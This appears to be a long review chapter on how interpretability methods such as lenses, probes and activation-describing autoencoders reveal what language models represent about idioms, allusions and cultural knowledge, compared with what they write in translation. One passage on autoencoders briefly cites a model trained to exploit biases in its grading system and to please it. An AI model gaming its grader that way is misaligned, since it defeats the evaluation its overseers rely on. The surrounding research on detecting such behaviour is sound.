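Qwen3-8B represents figurative language in Bengali better than it produces it. Directions calculated from Bengali text raised its success rates in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but directions from other languages did not improve its Bengali continuations. Even when asked outright for a figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced the right one in Bengali only 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral-3-8B. A model could similarly represent an idiom properly but write the target language too poorly to express it.

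### From a general mark to a particular meaning

A general mark would help a translator only if it led to the right meaning for the particular phrase. Metaphors provide the best evidence that it can do this. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, compared short English sentences such as "The wit is dry" and "The skin is dry" in seven models. The full stop after the sentence strongly influenced whether a model labelled the sentence metaphorical. Like "because" in the idiom experiments, the full stop comes just after the phrase, when the model has processed all the words.

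They then calculated a direction from literal to metaphorical sentences and added it while the model explained what a word meant. Llama-3.1-8B normally explained "icy", said of a pavement, as "extremely cold and slippery". With the direction added, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". Since the same direction worked for many different words but here produced a sense specific to "icy", it may switch the model between senses it already has stored. If idioms work the same way, a model could know an idiom and still translate it literally because the signal in this direction was too weak.

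The switch was unreliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction changed 44% of literal explanations to metaphorical ones, but reversing it changed only 3% of metaphorical explanations to literal ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because "warm coffee" is easier to reinterpret as a metaphor than "warm welcome" is to take literally. They left idioms out of one of their datasets, so the result may not apply to phrases whose meaning has little connection with their words.

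A direction that works on new material may still differ from one learned from that material. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect rhetorical questions on Twitter and another to detect them on Reddit. Each probe worked fairly well on the other site's questions, scoring a rhetorical question above a genuine one about 70% to 80% of the time. But the two probes ranked different questions as the most rhetorical. Of the questions in either probe's top fifth, often fewer than 20% were in both. One probe gave higher scores to questions that organise a long argument, and the other to short outbursts such as "Wait, what?"

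The same could be true of figurative language across languages. Liu and colleagues looked for a shared part by averaging the directions from all languages except the one being written. This average did at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. When they removed the shared part from a language's own direction, the remainder did worse in all 24 combinations. It still beat no steering in 52 of the 88 more detailed comparisons, so part of each direction seems to be specific to its language.

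### Proverbs, chengyu and allusions

Oh and colleagues traced two competing readings of idioms, but nobody seems to have done the same for proverbs, allusions or chengyu, which are Chinese set phrases, usually of four characters and often taken from old stories. The closest studies examine only what models write. *Chengyu-Bench* (2025) reports significant gaps between recognising chengyu and using them properly. In *WISDOM* (2026), a multilingual collection of proverbs, the strongest open model, Qwen3, scored only 0.31 when people judged its explanations. This is a problem for interpretability research, which depends on open models, because a model that never learned what a proverb means has no figurative reading to trace.

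Allusions are harder to recognise when they preserve less of the source. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to search Cormac McCarthy's novels for allusions to the Bible. The system found 75% of the known direct quotations but only 30% of the passages that rework a biblical image. Some of the misses may come from an earlier search step, because the models judge only the pairs of passages it selects.

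The two scores could be adapted to some of these cases. For 鸿雁, a Chinese sentence might read "A swan goose crosses the autumn sky, bringing", with "news" and "a letter" on one list and "rain" and "cold" on the other. If knocking out early layers at 鸿雁 lowered the score for "a letter", that would show that the model retrieves the bird's traditional role as a messenger. Testing whether it also retrieves the story of Su Wu would take separate lists.

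## Reading a model's layers as words and sentences

The scores that Oh and colleagues used for idioms depend on word lists prepared in advance. A lens doesn't need a list, because it ranks the model's whole vocabulary at every layer and token position. Researchers usually display the result as a grid, with the text's tokens running across, the layers upwards and the top-ranked word in each cell.

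### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the activation *h* from an earlier layer. If the matrix *W* holds the learned token vectors, one per row, and norm rescales the activation to a standard size, as the model does before scoring, the formula is:

scores = *W* norm(*h*)

These are the scores the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The model had to identify the animal as a spider to continue the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

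The logit lens works badly in early layers because they don't store information in the form that the final scoring step uses. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and an early layer stored "devil" in the first, but the scoring step calculated the score for "devil" from the second. The activation (1, 0) would contain the word, but the logit lens would give "devil" a score of 0.

The tuned lens is meant to correct this by using a separate conversion for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. That makes it good at predicting the output, but we want to see the model's intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on a question where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from a little over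 a third of the way through the model, with "Mars" only lower in the ranking. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from a term that is the same for every text.

For a mistranslated saying, a tuned lens might therefore show "Cao" at almost every layer, even if the model had briefly represented the meaning.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, designed the Jacobian lens to show these intermediate steps. They make a tiny change to an activation and calculate how the final vectors change, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. They average it over a thousand ordinary texts to get one matrix per layer:

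*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*), over texts and positions with *t′* ≥ *t*

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix before the usual scoring step:

probabilities = softmax(*W* norm(*J* *h*))

In the two-number example, *J* would move the first number into second place. The activation (1, 0) would become (0, 1), and "devil" would score 1.

In any single text, an activation might affect a word for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging across texts leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model write the word, now or later. A high rank for "devil" therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is about to write it.

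*J-Space* reports that on the spider sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, earlier than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, and the Jacobian lens recovered more of the steps on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and large on the other four, one of which had prompts in several languages. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, which the researchers regard as an advantage.

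Their charts of Claude models have three bands. The words from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The middle layers contain ideas related to the task, sometimes ones that appear in neither the text nor the answer. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in these layers, although the model wrote neither word. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token.

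### Predicted charts for the Cao Cao saying

Suppose a model is translating 说曹操，曹操到 and has written "Speak" so far. The chart below uses invented data to show what we might see if the model had retrieved the saying's meaning but the literal wording outweighed it.

| Layers | At the second 曹操 | At 到 | At the English word "Speak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last few | 到 | 。 | Cao |
| Middle | warlord | devil | devil |
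| First third | noise | noise | noise |

The top row contains only the model's next tokens, so at 到 it shows a Chinese full stop. The useful evidence is in the middle row. The next table extends the prediction to the five causes of a literal translation. These entries are all predictions, not results.

| Cause | Middle layers at 到 and the full stop | Middle layers at "Speak" |
|---|---|---|
| No unit formed | "warlord", "talk", "arrive" | "Cao" |
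| Meaning unknown | "saying" or "idiom", but nothing about coincidence | "Cao", perhaps with "saying" |
| Meaning outweighed | "devil" or "coincidence" | "devil", until "Cao" overtakes it |
| No way to express it | "coincidence", but not "devil" | "Cao", with "coincidence" lower down |
| Translation policy | "devil" or "coincidence" | "devil", until "Cao" overtakes it, perhaps with "literal" |

Someone arrives in both the figurative and the literal reading, so "arrive" isn't evidence for one over the other. "Coincidence" is better evidence that the model has found the figurative meaning, and "devil" suggests that it has also found the English counterpart. English words could well appear while the model is still reading Chinese. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer,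 大.

The charts for an outweighed meaning and a translation policy would look almost the same. The word "literal" appearing on the chart might distinguish them, but not if the instruction had already used it. In another experiment, models copied out an unrelated sentence after a prompt that mentioned a concept, and the mention alone put the concept at the top of the lens on most trials. So a prompt that warned a model about idioms could put "idiom" on the chart whether or not the model had noticed one.

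A word can also rank highly because the model is avoiding it. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name the country, or to name one the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the lens direction for "France" from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by answering "France". So "devil" might appear on a translation chart because a model with a policy of keeping foreign images is using that representation to avoid the English idiom, not because the model nearly wrote the word.

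### Using a property without naming it

These predictions assume that a model which recognises the saying represents it in a form the lens can turn into a word. An experiment in the same paper gives good reason to doubt this.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same short passage after one of two questions. They asked it either to predict the next word, which required using some property of the text, such as its tense, or to name that property. They then looked for the property's name among the lens's top ten words at each position in the passage.

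In one example, the model only had to continue a passage that led up to an adjective. It correctly chose one, "unacceptable", but the lens showed neither "adjective" nor "adj". When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. Similarly, "past" never appeared when the model had to continue a story in the past tense, but did when it was asked when the events took place. Four more examples, on dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, gave much the same result. In the dialect example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with the word "colour", so it was using the dialect even when the lens showed little or no sign of the dialect's name.

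The researchers confirmed that the information was there by building a probe for tense and removing the part that the lens could read. A real past-tense sentence still raised the probe's score by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

A translator can use an idiom without calling it one, so the model may have recognised the phrase even if "idiom" and "saying" don't appear on the chart. Asking the model whether the sentence contains an idiom might make the word appear, but it would also change what the chart measures.

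"Past" is a label for a kind of text, though, while "coincidence" is part of what the Cao Cao saying means. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the lens as a test of marking than as a test of retrieval. The lens often shows the content of an intermediate step, as with the spider, but another experiment shows that it can miss content too. A model that continued a passage with regular line breaks put its own breaks in about the right place, so it must have tracked the length of the lines, yet no numbers appeared on the chart. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions.

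Gurnee and colleagues think models do some things automatically, such as continuing a text or recalling a single fact, without the kind of representation the lens detects. Retrieving the meaning of a familiar idiom may be similar to recalling a fact. If so, the chart could be blank even if the model retrieved the meaning correctly.

### Finding a word that the model isn't using

The opposite mistake is also possible. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model different tasks on passages in languages such as Spanish. They measured how strongly the activations pointed along the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French", then swapped the two values and changed nothing else.

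After the swap, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared on the charts at similar rates for all these tasks, but changing it affected only some of the answers. If "devil" appeared on a chart, we would need to run the same kind of test before we could say that the meaning affected the translation.

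Translation in general seems to depend on what the lens reads. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its translations became much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. We can't tell from this whether idioms were responsible, because translation also requires choosing a word order, keeping track of who did what and writing the result, any of which could have suffered.

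### Noise, crowding and missing relations

The noisy first third of the chart includes the layers where small models appear to retrieve an idiom's meaning. In a model with 16 layers, the noise would cover about the first five. The chart therefore couldn't show the retrieval itself, though it might show the retrieved meaning in later layers if it was still there. If the meaning faded before the readouts became clear, the model would look as though it had never known the idiom.

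The early layers may still contain something a lens could read. Gurnee and colleagues say their method may just fail there, since it uses a single average to approximate everything that happens between an early layer and the last one. They have some evidence that the boundary between the early layers and the middle band is real. When they blended the starting vectors of two country names, the early layers also showed what looked like a blend, but from around the start of the middle band the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. However, two blended names are not much like a phrase with two established readings, which can apparently coexist until the end. The researchers also don't know whether smaller models have the same bands as Claude.

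It makes sense to check the readout immediately after an idiom, because the rest of a long sentence might displace it. In the middle layers, only about 25 lens directions were noticeably active at once, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were near the top of the readout at any point.

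A chart also lists words without the grammar that would show how they relate. For 鸿雁, "goose" and "letter" might appear together because the model has retrieved the image of a bird carrying a message, or because the poem has a goose in one line and a letter in the next. *J-Space* adds that words with several senses are hard to interpret, and that fragments of words can clutter the list. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of the top words at some positions.

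### Phrases of several tokens

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it can show "devil" but not "speak of the devil". In a story about blackmail, it could show only "black". For longer words and phrases, Gurnee and colleagues tried what they call a template lens. They asked Claude to write short passages leading up to a word *w*, each stopping just before it, and averaged the activations at the end. They then calculated a direction for the word:

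*t*(*w*) = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*μ*(*w*) − *μ*)

Here *μ*(*w*) is the average activation just before *w*, and *μ* is the average over all the words. Σ describes how activations usually vary, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of variation unrelated to *w*. The small number *λ* keeps the calculation stable.

The template lens found "blackmail" directly. It also worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse for longer words. When the researchers swapped Tchaikovsky's template for Beethoven's, a model asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* answered "German". But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, like the tuned lens, and each entry takes a few hundred runs of the model.

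A template for "speak of the devil" might detect any scene in which somebody walks in while others are talking about them, even in text with no saying in it, because most passages leading up to the phrase would describe that scene. A fair test would have to include Chinese sentences that describe the same coincidence in plain words.

A third version, the oracle lens, replaces the fixed list with a model trained to propose short phrases whose directions add up to roughly the activation. In the blackmail story it produced "blackmail him by revealing". At most positions its phrases resembled the text likely to come next, but at full stops, line breaks and similar places they were often comments on the situation. The full stop after 到 would therefore be a good place to look, although the model being studied might have moved on to its next task by then.

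### Describing an activation in sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn an activation into several short paragraphs of text. They train two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and predicts the original activation.

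If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gave 0.15, the share would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Their trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

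This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to good reconstructions and penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier style. They found little sign that the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

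Changing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the new rhyme was "mouse" or "house". So the descriptions have some connection with what the model writes next, although an edit that contains "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write that word. In a second experiment, they changed only "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers.

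For the Cao Cao saying, a description could in principle state that the phrase is a Chinese idiom and that someone has just turned up, which would be much easier to interpret than a list containing "devil". But each autoencoder works at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it can't show a meaning emerging and disappearing across layers. The choice of layer can also determine what the descriptions contain. In a model trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, descriptions from an autoencoder just before the midpoint included terms for that system and the model's efforts to please it. Descriptions from an autoencoder two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, but not the grading system.

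### The right theme and the wrong source

The descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims from them and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage didn't mention.

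The training method may help explain why such errors persist. Texts about Korean chronicles have a lot in common, so a reconstructor given the name of the wrong chronicle may still produce almost the right activation, and training would penalise the error only slightly. In the researchers' tests, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

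With an allusion, we usually want to know the source. Suppose a verbaliser described the line about the swan goose as "classical Chinese poetry about separation, recalling the story of Su Wu". The theme would be right even if the model under study had represented only a bird in autumn, and the verbaliser might have invented a specific name like Su Wu to fit the theme. If it named a different exiled official, the description would still have the right theme but fail to identify the allusion.

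Checking against the text doesn't help much here, because an allusion's source is normally absent from the text. A check for whether the passage mentions Su Wu would count a correct identification as false. The mention of the Korean annals might be another example. The passage didn't name them, but a model reading about Korean historical records could easily have represented the most famous ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their error rates apply to claims about the input, not to claims about what the model was computing.

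They suggest trusting a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were more often true. This is useful for ordinary claims, but I expect it to be less reliable for allusions.

 If the words of the poem remain in the activations at several positions, a verbaliser could make the same guess from them each time.

### Who recognised the allusion?

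Even when the verbaliser identifies an allusion correctly and repeatedly, it may have recognised the allusion itself, because it is also a language model. Descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word, so an activation can contain enough information to recover parts of it. Suppose a model read "the Hillman Imps of yesteryear" and interpreted it only as a remark about old cars. The activation at "yesteryear" might still preserve the wording. A verbaliser could then recover the phrase, recognise its resemblance to Villon's line and write that the text alludes to a French poem, even though the first model had missed the allusion.

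The verbaliser starts as a copy of that model, so it probably knows the same poems. Its task also resembles explaining the phrase, which models often do better than translating it. Using the verbaliser could therefore raise the same problem as asking a model what a phrase means, though less obviously.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the general risk as the most worrying difference from simpler methods such as probes. They also argue that a verbaliser has less opportunity to make its own inferences than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one activation and not the whole text. That argument is reasonable for a judgement that depends on clues scattered over several pages, but less reassuring for an allusion of four or five words, which might all be recoverable from the activation at a single position.

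Two methods disagreed about an inference of this kind in one case, where Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a distressed English message that mentioned vodka partway through. The verbaliser's descriptions already referred to Russian at positions before that word. Gurnee and colleagues later gave an AI investigator the Jacobian lens at one layer of the model, and the investigator found nothing specifically Russian at those positions. Either the lens missed signs of Russian or the verbaliser added them.

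Other evidence supported the verbaliser here. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and they later found faulty training examples that paired English prompts with replies in other languages. If a verbaliser reported an allusion, that would need independent evidence too, such as a change in the translation when researchers altered the model's internal representation of the supposed source.

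### Asking an activation about culture

A decoder can also answer a specific question about an activation instead of describing it freely. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) trained a separate decoder for each layer of three open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The models answered English questions about everyday life in different countries, such as which snacks people eat at shopping malls in South Korea. The researchers gave the decoders activations from the instruction after each question ("Answer with a single term") and asked what the model was thinking about.

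For the Korean question, the decoders for the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B produced irrelevant remarks about infinity and time. The decoded text mentioned a snack at layer 8, a snack in Japan at layers 10 to 14, and Korean snacks at layer 18. The model's eventual answer, *hotteok*, a sweet filled pancake, appeared at layer 22. Across many questions, the topic tended to appear first, then the culture, then the answer, and a neighbouring or unrelated culture often appeared before the right one.

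The right culture also appeared in later layers for countries that are probably less common in the training data. In one set of questions, China first appeared in the decoders' output at layer 12.8 on average, but Algeria only at layer 21.9. If allusions behaved similarly, a chart might show a better-known story before the right one, and a researcher looking at a single layer could mistake an intermediate step for the model's final interpretation.

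Yu and colleagues checked that the decoders were using the activations by comparing the decoders' output with the reasons the model later gave for its answer. From layer 6 onwards, the output matched those reasons more closely than it did with activations taken from science questions, so the decoders were not just making up plausible answers from the question they had been asked.

This control doesn't show whether the wrong cultures came from the model under study or from the decoder. Japan was the most common wrong answer for Llama, whatever the correct country, while for Gemma it was the United States. The model under study may default to one country, but the decoder might also name a familiar country when the activation is unclear. If the decoder answered "Japan" just as often for activations from physics questions, the default would probably come from the decoder.

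The Korean question also named South Korea, so the decoder only had to recover a country that was already in the text. Recovering the source of an allusion is harder, because the model has to recall it from memory. A direct question such as "Which story is the model thinking about?" would make the decoder's answer less reliable by suggesting that there is a story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering decoders and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points. The decoders also sometimes invented confident answers based on what the question had suggested.

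## Knowledge that is present inside but missing from the output

A model that can explain a phrase but still mistranslates it has failed to use information it contains. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) go further, arguing that models often represent the right content about mythology internally and lose it only when putting it into words. If they are right, and if the same holds for allusions, training a model on more stories would do little to improve its translations, because the problem would be in its last few layers.

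### Naming the gods of ten cultures

Chelombitko and colleagues took 27 roles from a standard index of folk-literature motifs, such as the sun god, the household spirit and death personified. They recorded who fills each role in ten mythologies: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. The sun god, for example, is Surya in India, Amaterasu in Japan and Päivä in Finland. They then tested 18 open models, with roughly 1 to 34 billion parameters, on the 270 combinations of role and culture.

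For the probe, a model read a sentence such as "Surya embodies the role of sun-god", which never mentions the culture. A classifier then used the activations at the name to predict which of the ten cultures the name came from. For free naming, the model had to name, for example, the sun god in Indian mythology. The researchers asked in five wordings and required at least three correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model saw the ten names for a role and picked the one from a given culture. Guessing would score 10% on both the probe and the multiple-choice test.

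| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 69% | 96% | 42% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

The researchers then sorted the combinations by whether the probe and the free answer were each right. Two small figures among the averages below were calculated from the others.

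| | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | about 14% | 65% |
| Probe wrong | about 3% | 18% |

"Probe right, output wrong" was the largest of the four groups in every model, at 51% to 76%. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models distinguish the cultures internally but lose the distinction in the final step from activations to words. The gap between the probe and free naming was smaller in larger models within each family, but it remained in every family.

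The two tables don't quite agree. Correct names make up only 17% of the second table, although the models averaged 26% on free naming. Some of the paper's other figures predate a rescoring of the answers, and these may too. The ranking probably still holds, because if the probe is right 79% of the time and the model names the figure 26% of the time, the probe must be right and the name wrong in at least 53% of combinations.

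### Recognising a name and recalling it

The probe's 79% is less impressive given that a classifier that saw only the spelling of the names, in fragments of two to four letters, got 60% right. Spelling alone suggests that Väinämöinen is Finnish and Takemikazuchi is Japanese. The models' activations added 19 points on average, and almost nothing for Gemma-4-E2B. Many combinations would therefore count as "probe right" even for a model whose training data contained no myths.

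Some names also fill several roles. Väinämöinen fills three of the Finnish ones and Loki three of the Norse ones. If a name appears in both the probe's training data and its test data, the probe can succeed by memorising the name. The role comes after the name, so it can't affect the activations at "Loki" or help to tell the repeated entries apart. The spelling baseline also benefits from repeated names, so they don't account for the 19 points. But they make 79% a poor guide to how the probe would do on names that aren't in its training data.

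The larger problem is that the probe predicts a culture from a name, while the free question requires the model to produce a name from a culture and a role. Someone can tell that Ilmarinen is Finnish without being able to name the smith of Finnish mythology, just as most people recognise far more words in a foreign language than they can produce. So a model might contain all the cultural information the probe detected and still have no way to retrieve the name.

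The multiple-choice test controls for the probe's limited set of options by giving the model the same number. Average accuracy on this test was 67%, 41 points higher than in free naming, so that part of the gap between the probe and free naming appears only when the model has to produce the name itself. Phi-4 scored 86% on both the probe and multiple choice, but 31% on free naming.

This rules out the possibility that the gap comes only from comparing a ten-way choice with an open question. But the options still supply the name, so the test measures recognition again. All ten options fill the same role, so a model can ignore the role and pick whichever name looks Finnish. Five of the newer models scored higher on multiple choice than the probe did, by as much as 27 points for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The probe evidently missed a good deal of usable information in those models, so we can't treat its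 score as the total information present before later stages lose some of it.

Free naming was also hard for reasons unrelated to the models. "Magic weapon" and "devil/demon figure" have several defensible answers in most mythologies. The expected Norse sun god is Baldr, so a model that answered Sól, the sun personified, would be marked wrong. The full list labels one role "Thunder-god's weapon", but the expected answers are Zeus for Greece and *vajra*, which is a weapon, for India. The main text calls the same role "the supreme sky god". If the models received the first wording, a model that answered "thunderbolt" for Greece would have lost the point.

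Chelombitko and colleagues rescored all 48,568 answers under stricter rules and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the results don't depend on generous marking. But a reasonable answer that isn't on the list is still marked wrong under stricter rules. They also found that models did best on roles that popular reference works associate with a single figure, as we'd expect if ambiguity accounts for some of the errors.

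### Where the wrong answers go

Most of the researchers' evidence on wrong answers counts against their explanation that names from dominant traditions, mainly Greek and Roman, displace the others. They report that models tended to refuse, hedge or name a plausible figure from the correct mythology. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, the five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If Zeus were displacing Perun, the Slavic thunder god, the model should answer "Zeus" repeatedly. Varied answers are more typical of a model that doesn't know the name, or has only a weak memory of it.

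The best sign of displacement comes from the multiple-choice test, where 49% of the wrong answers to Roman questions were the Greek figure in the same role, compared with about 11% if errors were random. But at least five of the 27 roles have the same name in both mythologies (Deucalion, Prometheus, Apollo, Orpheus and Semele). If Apollo appeared twice among the options, a model could not tell which one was Roman, however much it knew. Picking between such duplicates at random would produce nearly half of these errors.

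The researchers also used the logit lens to find where the failure happens, by checking when the expected name reached the top of the ranking. It did so for 5% of combinations only in the last 12% of the layers, and in most models it never did so for 25%. These results give no sign of names that appear in the middle layers and then drop out, although the logit lens can miss content there.

Copying activations between questions about different cultures switched the preferred name most often in the last quarter of the network. This method would produce a late peak in almost any task, because by the last layer the vector at the final position already determines the next word, so copying it carries one question's answer into the other. The test also covered only five roles and four pairs of cultures.

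Asking in another language gives better evidence that models know names they don't produce. Chelombitko and colleagues asked models the same questions in English and in languages such as Finnish, Hindi and Mandarin. Models did slightly better in English overall, but they did better on Finnish and Chinese mythology when asked in Finnish and Mandarin. Counting a name as known if most answers in either language were right raised the average score from 26% to 34%. Some of that gain could come from having ten attempts instead of five, so the researchers also tried ten questions in English with 12 models. Those models scored 28% with two languages and 23% with English alone.

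So models know some names that they fail to give when asked in English. But the controlled gain is about five percentage points, far below the 65% in the table. Other questions might recover more, but nobody has shown that models know most of the missing names.

### Confusion before the answer

CultureScope, the 2025 version of the study that Yu and colleagues later revised as *CulTrace*, found that models mix up cultures in their internal representations. According to Chelombitko and colleagues, it measured how much models entangle less-documented cultures with dominant ones before writing an answer. The least-documented cultures were less susceptible, because the models had too little information about them to confuse.

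In the revised study, mistaken paths like the one through Japan to Korean snacks were more common for less-represented cultures. Yu and colleagues suggest intervening in the layers where the model settles on a culture, whereas Chelombitko and colleagues recommend remedies at the output, such as looking names up in a database or asking in two languages.

Both groups could be right about their own tasks. A name like Takemikazuchi almost identifies its culture by itself, so the model has little to confuse. To answer a question about what people eat in shopping malls, the model has to recall the answer. Translating an allusion is closer to the second case, because the model has to recall Su Wu from a line about a goose that doesn't name him.

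*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) offers more direct evidence that models have cultural knowledge they don't use. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many separate features, to find those associated with particular cultures. Strengthening these features while the model wrote brought out much rarer cultural concepts than prompting did. Strengthening features for a whole culture is unlikely to supply the name of an obscure dish or festival, so the model probably had the name stored already. The benefit varied between cultures, which suggests that for some the knowledge was missing.

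The language of a question may affect which facts a model can reach, though the reason isn't obvious. *Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traced the features and connections that Gemma 2 2B used to answer 50 questions about everyday culture, which were adapted to seven countries and translated. It scored the overlap between pairs of these internal paths from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). The overlap ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 when the language stayed the same and the country changed, but was at most 0.03 when the country stayed the same and the question moved between unrelated languages, such as Korean and Spanish.

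This is consistent with a model that stores cultural facts separately for each language, but the language of the question and answer could also explain it. Part of any path consists of features that process the words of the question and produce the words of the answer, and these have to differ between Korean and Spanish. A model could therefore look up the same fact in the same place in both languages and still score close to zero.

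### The translation barrier

A better test of the general claim would look for the missing answer inside the model. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for single words in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They propose that a model first finds the right concept, often as a word in a better-resourced language, and then converts it into the target language. If the second stage fails, the model has found the right concept but still gives a wrong translation.

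They used 400 words, divided equally between nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Two models with eight billion parameters each, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, translated the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, 108 language pairs in all. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last ten layers and checked whether a layer's output matched a correct translation in any language except the source. For each word *x*, they calculated:

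loss(*x*) = (best score at any layer before the last) − (score at the last layer)

A score is 1 for a correct word and 0 for a wrong one, so the loss is 1 when the right concept appeared earlier but the final translation was wrong. Adding up the losses and dividing by the number of wrong translations gives the share of failures that happened in the second stage. If a model mistranslated 40 words, and the right concept had appeared earlier for 28 of them, the share would be 70%.

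Second-stage failures made up more than half of all failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. The problem was worst for languages with little training data. When Llama-3.1 translated from Spanish into Marathi, 91% of its failures were of this kind. In about 92% of correct translations, for both models, the concept had also appeared earlier in another language.

The method can also detect failures to understand the source. Aya-23 doesn't officially support Telugu, and when it translated from Telugu, the right concept appeared in the middle layers for only 25% of words. Second-stage losses accounted for 18% of failures. In a smaller test on four language pairs, the right concept appeared about as often in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 as in the smaller version. The larger model was better at expressing it, but losses were still common.

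One weakness is that the intermediate answer is judged by a looser standard than the final one. It can match in any of dozens of languages and at any of several layers, while the final answer has to be right in one language at one layer. If the correct answer were "cat", a model that wavered between "cat" and "dog" before outputting "dog" would count as having understood the word but failed to translate it. Checking how often the middle layers also match a closely related wrong word could show roughly how much this matters.

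The translation barrier hypothesis fits some idiom errors better than others. Bafna and colleagues found that when the target language was English, the right word appeared early and usually stayed, so there was hardly a second stage that could fail. The hypothesis therefore explains "speak Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives" poorly. It could apply when a model translates an English idiom into Marathi, but to translate "kick the bucket" by its meaning, the model needs only the Marathi for "die", which is at least as common a word as "bucket". A model that had found the meaning but struggled to write Marathi should sometimes produce a clumsy paraphrase or a garbled word rather than a neat literal rendering.

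### How much of the work happens in English

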